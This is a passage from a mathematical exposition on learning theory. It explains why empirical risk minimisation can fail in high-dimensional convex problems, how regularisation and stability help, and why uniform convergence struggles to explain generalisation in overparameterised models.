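The best parameter is 0, whose loss is always zero. But for every n, almost surely some coordinate j is missing from all n observations. The unit vector e_j then has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1/2. Both 0 and e_j therefore minimise the empirical risk, so ERM can return either one.

This does not contradict the basic theorem, because the ball is closed and bounded but not compact. The vectors e_1, e_2, ... are all √2 apart, so finitely many small balls cannot cover them. The minimisers converge to 0 coordinate by coordinate, since every fixed coordinate is eventually revealed and must then be zero, but their risk need not converge to the risk at 0.

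A tie-breaking rule that prefers short vectors would solve this problem, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the tie. They add the term

0.01 Σ 2^(−i) (θ_i − 1)²

to the loss, which makes the empirical minimiser unique. It cannot lie inside the ball, because moving a missing coordinate towards 1 would lower the empirical risk. So it has length 1, and on a fresh observation

R(θ̂_n) ≥ E √(Σ α_i θ̂_i²) ≥ E Σ α_i θ̂_i² = 1/2

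The parameter 0 has a risk of only 0.01. ERM therefore fails at every sample size.

### Why a small penalty helps

The problem is still learnable, because the learner can instead minimise R_n(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² for some λ > 0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this works for every convex loss with Lipschitz constant L on a ball of radius B, in any dimension. It works because the regularised minimiser is stable, meaning that replacing one observation hardly changes it.

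Let θ̂ be the penalised minimiser, and let θ̂′ be the one after an independent copy replaces X_i. The penalty makes the criterion curve upwards, so its value at θ̂′ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖². But the old and new criteria differ in only one of n terms, so the excess is at most (2L/n)‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖. Together these give

‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ ≤ 4L/(λn)

and the loss at any observation changes by at most 4L²/(λn). Now θ̂′ does not depend on X_i, so its expected loss there equals its expected risk. The expected risk of θ̂ therefore exceeds its expected empirical risk by at most 4L²/(λn). The penalty costs at most λB²/2, and so

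E R(θ̂) − R* ≤ λB²/2 + 4L²/(λn)

With L = B = 1 and n = 10,000, the best λ is about 0.028, and the expected excess risk is at most 0.028.

In the example with ten observations, the first missing coordinate is typically around the thousandth. Moving along it from 0 to 1 lowers the added term by only about 10^(−303), so any reasonable penalty outweighs the gain.

Bounding the length of θ cannot replace the penalty here, because the right bound depends on the true centre, which the learner does not know. The bound has to shrink to 0 if the centre is 0, and tend to 1 if the centre is e_1.

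None of this restores uniform convergence. The penalty adds the same amount to the risk and the empirical risk, so the gap at e_j is still 1/2. Strict consistency fails too. If we count a penalty with λ = 1/2 as part of the original loss, ERM is consistent, with an expected excess risk of order 1/n. But if j is a missing coordinate, 0.2e_j has a risk of 0.11 and an empirical risk of 0.01, which violates the definition of strict consistency at c = 0.1. Once the centre is unknown, no parameter dominates the others on every possible observation, so this is not a trivial case in Vapnik's sense.

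Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a problem with bounded loss is learnable at a single rate for all distributions if and only if some stable method comes close to minimising the empirical risk as n grows.

### How many observations ERM needs

In d dimensions, the example above defeats ERM only while n is below about log₂ d. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised this to a multiple of d. The construction starts from 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose inner products with each other are at most 1/2. Each observation is a random subset V that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

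max(1/2, max over w in V of ⟨w, θ⟩)

If n ≤ d/6, then with probability above one half, some vector w is in none of the n subsets. Such a w has the lowest possible empirical risk, 1/2, but its true risk is 3/4.

With d = 6,000 and exactly 2^1000 vectors, the probability that at least one vector is missing from all the subsets is 63% after 1,000 observations and about one in a million after 1,020. Once every vector has appeared, any parameter with an empirical risk of 1/2 has an inner product of at most 1/2 with all of them, so its risk is also 1/2 and exact ERM succeeds. The uniform gap is still almost 1/4 after 1,020 observations, because some vectors have appeared in only about three of the subsets. The gap falls below 0.1 at all of these vectors only after about 8,400 observations. ERM therefore succeeds with far fewer observations than uniform convergence requires, but only if the optimiser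 is accurate, because one of the rarely seen vectors has an empirical risk only 0.0015 above the minimum and an excess risk of 1/4.

Feldman proved that uniform convergence to within ε can require on the order of d/ε² observations, and that ERM can require d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that d/ε + 1/ε² observations are enough for every ERM, up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, uniform convergence requires ten million observations, ERM about 110,000, and the penalised method 10,000.

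Why does ERM need fewer? Suppose the losses are smooth and the risk minimiser θ* lies inside the ball. Carmon and colleagues consider

l(θ, x) − l(θ*, x) − ⟨∇l(θ*, x), θ − θ*⟩

By convexity this is never negative, and its expectation is R(θ) − R* because the risk has zero gradient at θ*. If a bounded, non-negative variable has mean 2ε, the probability that its average over n observations falls below ε is exponentially small in εn, whereas the exponent is only of order ε²n for a variable that can take either sign. With non-negativity, a net of about (1/ε)^d points therefore needs n of order d/ε. The inner product involves the gradient only at θ*, and the average of that gradient has length about 1/√n in any dimension, which adds the 1/ε² to the required n.

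Feldman's problem has both good and bad minimisers, and it remained open for ten years whether every minimiser could fail in a problem of moderate dimension. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed such a problem in dimension 6n. With probability at least one half, the empirical minimiser is unique, and both it and every parameter whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum have excess risk of at least a fixed constant. In the older example, by contrast, some good parameters had empirical risk exponentially close to the minimum.

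Burla and Livni split the parameter into two parts. A linear term moves the first part towards a record of which observations are in the sample, and a convex term linking the two parts then moves the second towards a bad minimiser for that sample. Adding random linear noise to Feldman's loss would not be enough, because the noise term obeys a uniform law and so cannot select a bad minimiser that depends on the sample.

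The penalised method succeeds with a slack of order n^(−1/2). For a slack between the two orders (10^(−6) and 10^(−2) when n = 10,000), it is unknown whether there is a problem on which all near-minimisers fail.

The result also limits how long gradient descent can safely run. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), its excess risk is of order n^(−1/2) on every such convex problem. Burla and Livni show that the excess risk can reach a constant once the step size times the number of steps is of order n^(3/2). For n = 10,000, a hundred million steps are safe, but ten thousand times as many at the same step size can overfit. Their bound does not cover smooth losses.

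Some methods learn without coming close to minimising the empirical risk. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a problem where one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each observation once, reaches a low risk while its empirical risk stays above the minimum by a constant. The problem's dimension is only slightly larger than n. According to *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), some algorithms need far fewer observations than the bound for ERM.

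### More parameters than observations

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, even when some labels are wrong, and still predict well. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, that no two-sided uniform bound can explain some such cases, even if the bound only has to cover the parameters that the algorithm reaches on typical samples.

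In a simple linear example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input coordinate equals y, and the other 10,000 are independent normal noise, each with mean zero and variance 0.02. The learner computes the weight vector w = Σ y_i x_i from 100 observations and classifies x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. On a fresh input, the useful coordinate contributes 100 to y⟨w, x⟩ and the noise coordinates contribute a random term with a standard deviation of about 20, so the classifier makes a mistake less than once in a million inputs on average.

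On a training input, the junk also contributes its own squared length, about 200. Reversing the sign of all the junk in the sample gives a new sample that is just as typical, but y⟨w, x⟩ is about 100 − 200 = −100 on each of its observations, so w misclassifies all of them. A uniform bound has to cover the error of w on this new sample as well as on the one it was learned from, so it cannot be much below 1.

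This error is in the harmless direction, since the empirical risk is too high, and the one-sided law that Vapnik and Chervonenkis identified allows it. In her UBC lecture slides *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022), Danica Sutherland argues that needing only the one-sided law helps less than one might hope, because existing proofs that bound one side can usually bound the other too.

The slides study a regression version. Let y = x + e, where x and the noise e are standard normal, and add D junk inputs with variance λ/D each. The learner takes the shortest weight vector that fits all n observations exactly. If D is much larger than n, the junk vectors of different observations are nearly orthogonal, and fitting residuals r_i with them adds Σ r_i²/λ to the squared length. The weight w_1 on x therefore nearly minimises

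w_1² + (1/λ) Σ (y_i − w_1 x_i)²

which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty. If λ/n tends to zero, w_1 tends to 1. On fresh inputs the junk adds a variance of only about n/D. The learner has fitted all the noise, and its risk still approaches 1, the lowest possible.

The usual uniform law cannot hold here. The chosen predictor has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk near 1, so its gap is about 1. Reversing the junk widens the gap to about 3, because the residuals become 2e_i and the empirical risk rises to about 4.

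Risk and empirical risk are not uniformly close even over the ball of weight vectors no longer than the learner's. For n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the learner's vector has a squared length of about 101, of which 100 comes from fitting noise. Some vectors of that length combine x with junk that happens to correlate with x in the sample, and their risk exceeds their empirical risk by more than 10. As n/λ grows, the uniform gap over the ball tends to infinity.

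Lijia Zhou, Frederic Koehler, Sutherland and Nathan Srebro restrict the comparison further, to predictors in the ball that also fit the data exactly. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that all such predictors have a risk of at most

B² T/n

apart from lower-order terms, where B is the radius of the ball and T the total second moment of the inputs. With the numbers above, this is 101 × 101/10,000, or about 1.02, very close to the true value of 1. The bound also covers fits that are not the shortest. A predictor 10% longer that fits the data exactly has a risk of at most about 1.23.

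It is debatable whether this is still uniform convergence, because the set now depends on the sample and the bound tends to the noise level instead of zero. UBC points out that bounds restricted to predictors with no training error have been standard since the early 1980s for problems where some predictor makes no mistakes. The constant matters much more with noisy data, where a bound twice as large would not prove consistency, though it would be a respectable result in most of learning theory. The proof relies heavily on Gaussian inputs, but others have found related results for fits with the smallest sum of absolute weights and for two-layer networks with random features.

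In 2020, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed another approach, which is to prove uniform convergence for a simpler surrogate of the learned predictor and separately bound the difference between their risks. In the regression example, one can drop the junk weights and apply the ordinary uniform law to the single weight on x.

Evidence since then is mixed. Nakakita's bound for logistic regression shows that a uniform bound can be informative with more parameters than observations, if the inputs have a low effective rank. Finzi and colleagues' bound for language models is also informative, but it depends on the selected model being compressible. A single bound on the gap for every model in the class would be useless.

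Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, abandon the worst case altogether. Their learner averages the predictions of all models, weighted by how well they fit the data. Let W be the share of the initial weight on models within ε bits per observation of the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner's average excess log loss over n successive predictions is then at most

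ε + (1/n) log₂(1/W)

If W = 2^(−1000) and n = 100,000, the second term is 0.01 bits, however many parameters the models have. The bound assumes that the true distribution is in the class, and W can be tiny if that distribution is complicated. The bound also does not cover ERM, which picks a single model.

In Burla and Livni's convex problem, every solution with nearly the lowest empirical risk generalises poorly, while stochastic gradient descent and the penalised method succeed. This counts against the idea, which some researchers suspect is true, that a typical solution that fits the data generalises whichever algorithm finds it. A general explanation of generalisation therefore has to refer to the algorithm or to special features of the data. The result does not show that neural networks trained on real data resemble this worst case.

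### A growing sample and the sample at hand

None of these examples contradicts the theorem that the uniform law holds for a fixed compact Θ and a continuous, dominated loss. They use an infinite-dimensional ball, a dimension that grows with n, or a sample that is small for its dimension. If D is fixed in the junk regression and n grows, the learner almost surely can no longer fit the noise exactly once n exceeds D + 1, and the uniform gap tends to zero on any closed ball of weights.

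Whether the theorem is informative at a given n is a separate question, and a low dimension does not settle it. Feldman shows that for convex losses with values in [0, 1] but no common Lipschitz constant, no sample size is enough for ERM under all distributions, even on a disc in the plane. To see how this can happen, choose N points w on the unit circle. Again let each observation be a random subset V that contains each point with probability 1/2, with loss

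max(0, max over w in V of [1 − (1 − ⟨w, θ⟩)/s])

For small enough s, each point of V has its own narrow cap at the edge of the disc, where the loss rises from 0 to 1. For any fixed N and s, ERM is consistent because the loss is continuous and bounded and the disc is compact. But with N = 2^n points, there is a 63% chance that at least one is missing from all n subsets. ERM may then choose that point, which has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1/2. Twenty observations are therefore too few when V has about a million points, and the required sample size grows without limit as N increases.
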